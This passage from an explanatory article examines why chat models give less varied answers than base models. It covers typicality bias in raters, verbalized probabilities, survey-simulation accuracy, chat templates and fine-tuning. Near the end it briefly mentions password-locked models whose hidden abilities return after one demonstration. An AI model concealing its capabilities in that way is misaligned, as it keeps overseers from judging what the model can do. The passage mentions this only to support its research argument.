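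None of these tasks is an opinion survey. The closest simulates conversations in which one person asks another to donate to Save the Children. Each model played the person being asked, using a real participant's persona, and the researchers compared the donations with those of 200 real people. The distance in the table is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, so zero is a perfect match. Asking for probabilities halved this distance. However, choosing at random among the candidate replies gave a smaller distance (0.198) than following the stated probabilities (0.246). The two versions also differed in how many candidates the model wrote, but the result gives little reason to think that the probabilities were accurate.

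A separate test compared Claude 4 Sonnet's answers with a large sample of web text. When asked to name a US state, the model said California 95 times out of 100. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between single answers and how often each state appears as an answer in the web text was 0.759. The researchers then asked for every possible answer with its probability, and the divergence between those probabilities and the web text was only 0.150. A plain list scored 0.438, because it named every state once. The stated probabilities therefore contained information about which states people mention. But a model could produce similar figures by reasoning that writers mention populous states more often, without access to the probabilities its base model would have used.

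### Why raters may favor familiar answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers during alignment training. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If two replies are equally good, raters will then more often choose the one that sounds typical. The researchers call this *typicality bias* and write the reward for reply y to prompt x as

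r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x)

where π_base is the base model's probability for the reply and α is the strength of the bias. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model that gets the most reward is

π_chat(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(quality(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally good replies, so among them training only raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. This sharpens the distribution uniformly and erases nothing. If typicality bias were the whole explanation, the lost variety would clearly have been suppressed.

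To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If β is 0.1, an α of 0.57 makes γ equal to 6.7, enough to raise the favorite on the education question from 54 to 96 percent.

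That calculation probably exaggerates the effect on written replies. The estimate of α uses the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token reply. For a reply of that length, α would be 0.0057 and γ would be 1.06, which would raise the probability of a favored answer from 54 percent to only 55 percent. HelpSteer is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than that it causes most of the collapse.

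Preference ratings also can't explain the narrowing that happens before anyone collects them. Tulu's single answers had already lost much of their variety after the first stage, which trains on example answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This counts against the idea that models write predictably because they have learned to prefer such text, though it doesn't contradict typicality bias, which is a bias in the human raters.

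The researchers also prove that asking for probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution, whereas asking for a plain list can at best give its items equal weight. Because the proof assumes that the model writes down the right probabilities, it shows that the format can express the distribution but not whether a chat model can supply it.

### Describing a spread of opinion and answering with it

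Verbalized Sampling asks a model for each answer with its probability, which on a survey question with four options amounts to asking for percentages. Meister and colleagues tested something close to this on opinions a year earlier, when they compared written percentages, strings of 30 simulated answers and token probabilities. The table shows the total variation distance between each method's results and real groups' answers. The last column gives the results for token probabilities after temperature adjustment.

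| Model | Written percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Same, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured | not measured |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not measured | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every answer equal weight produces an error of 0.363. Every model did better than that with both its written percentages and its strings, so both contained some information about the groups. Opus was the best at stating percentages but among the worst at producing a matching string, where its error was 44 percent larger. For GPT-3.5 the increase was only 9 percent. Models' ability to describe a spread of answers evidently varies separately from their ability to generate one.

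The temperature column shows that the two models' answers had narrowed in different ways. Flattening GPT-4's token probabilities reduced the distance from 0.550 to 0.273, well below the distance for equal weights. GPT-4's answers therefore still contained much of the information about which views are popular, but its probabilities were overconfident. Flattening hardly helped Llama, yet the percentages it wrote out were almost as good as GPT-4's, so it still had information about the public that its answers did not reflect.

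These figures are averages over two kinds of prompt, one of which supplied the group's real percentages on five similar questions, so some of the accuracy may have come from those percentages. Meister and colleagues did not test base models, so nobody can work out what share of a base model's spread these methods restored.

They also asked crowd workers to estimate how groups would answer. On the two datasets the workers saw, their estimates had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages. The model did a little better than people guessing about strangers. Such people can estimate a group's answers without being able to answer as its members would.

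One of Meister and colleagues' datasets helps to test whether models know a group's opinions or have memorized polls. They asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The ratings were new, so no model could have memorized them. Models adapted to a group's opinions less well here than on Pew's questions, as we would expect if they had memorized Pew's polls. But the crowd workers also found the books harder, so people's taste in books may be less predictable.

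When told to answer as Democrats, the models chose "very likely to read" 25 percent of the time, about twice the real figure of 12 percent, and "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats. With no published results to draw on, the models seem to have relied on a stereotype.

The distinction matters less to someone who only needs varied survey answers. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and using an ordinary program to draw answers at random in those proportions. The resulting answers match the public's about as closely as the percentages do, although the program makes the random choices instead of the model.

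### Removing the chat template

Removing the chat template is an even cleaner test than rewording a question, because it adds no text that could itself make the answers more varied. *The Price of Format* tested this on five chat models and nine tasks, which covered commonsense answers, story endings and open requests such as inventing a news headline. Each model received the same instruction with its full template and with no formatting. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of stories, the average distance in meaning between two of Llama-3-8B's endings doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

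The conversational format affected variety more than the template's exact markers did. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly, and plain labels for the user and the assistant still left answers less varied than the bare instruction did. Asking a model to be creative within its template gave uneven results. It closed 92 percent of the gap in variety between the template and the bare instruction on news headlines but 9 percent on one set of stories, and it made book recommendations less varied.

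The main comparison doesn't include a variety score for base models, so it can't show what share of the original variety returned. Some of the variety that returned may also be unwelcome, because the measures count any difference between two answers, including differences that come from ignoring the request. When the researchers trained their own chat model from a small Llama, removing the template lowered its instruction-following score from 0.309 to 0.165, slightly below the base model's 0.180.

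The tasks did not cover opinions. Results from Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the template is a smaller part of the cause for opinions.

*The Price of Format* trained a version of its chat model on data that was one third unformatted text. Within the template, this closed only 18 percent of the difference on the story task above. The result matters for attempts to restore variety by fine-tuning on web text, because a model may need training inside the template to give varied answers there.

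### Where example answers fail

Adding examples to a prompt often doesn't help a chat model enough to match its base model, though it should help more than rewording the question because examples show what kind of variety the user wants. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, chat models given examples were less accurate than their base models in nearly half of the comparisons, and in free text their loss was higher in 117 of 144.

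This conflicts less with Verbalized Sampling than it seems, because a model asked for several jokes can already write them, whereas examples from an unusual respondent have to override what the model would otherwise predict.

Prompting may restore much of a model's ability to list the views people hold without repairing its ability to work out which of them a particular person holds. The donation test fits this. Asking for probabilities halved the distance between the real and simulated distributions, but the average error for each individual's donation fell only from 0.649 to 0.625.

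### When prompting recovers part of the gap and fine-tuning the rest

In the donation test, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 739 of the real conversations, after which its donations were at a distance of 0.119 from people's. The prompt alone achieved 71 percent of the improvement from 0.390 to 0.119. This doesn't show that fine-tuning was needed for the rest, because the prompted figures are averages over other, mostly much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.114 with the prompt alone, while Llama-3.1-70B, the closest relative of the fine-tuned model, reached only 0.303. The 739 conversations may also have taught the small model how much people usually give.

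A cleaner comparison would use one chat model and its base model, and a score that flattening the distribution of answers can't improve. The figures below, which are invented, show how often each model puts the right option in second place. Guessing would score 33 percent.

| Model | Its own answers | Percentages it writes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | not needed |
| Chat model | 40% | 60% |
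| Chat model after a small fine-tune | 70% | to be measured |

The chat model scored 60 percent when it wrote out percentages, so it still held enough information to recover 20 of the 30 points it had lost. It may also have held the information for the other 10 points in a form that ordinary prompts couldn't recover, as with the password-locked models, whose hidden abilities returned only after training on one demonstration. Or the training data may have supplied that information, whether or not the model once held it. Prompting therefore gives only a minimum for how much was suppressed.

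Filling the empty cell would help explain the fine-tune. If the tuned model's written percentages stay at 60 percent while its answers reach 70, its answers draw on something the percentages don't, perhaps the base model's way of answering. If both reach 70, the fine-tune either taught the model about the public or made more of its knowledge accessible, and telling which would require tests on unrelated subjects.

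If the tuned model's answers had stopped at 60 percent, the most likely explanation would be that fine-tuning had only connected its answers to percentages the chat model could already write. The answers should then also repeat the mistakes in those percentages, such as putting the same wrong option second.
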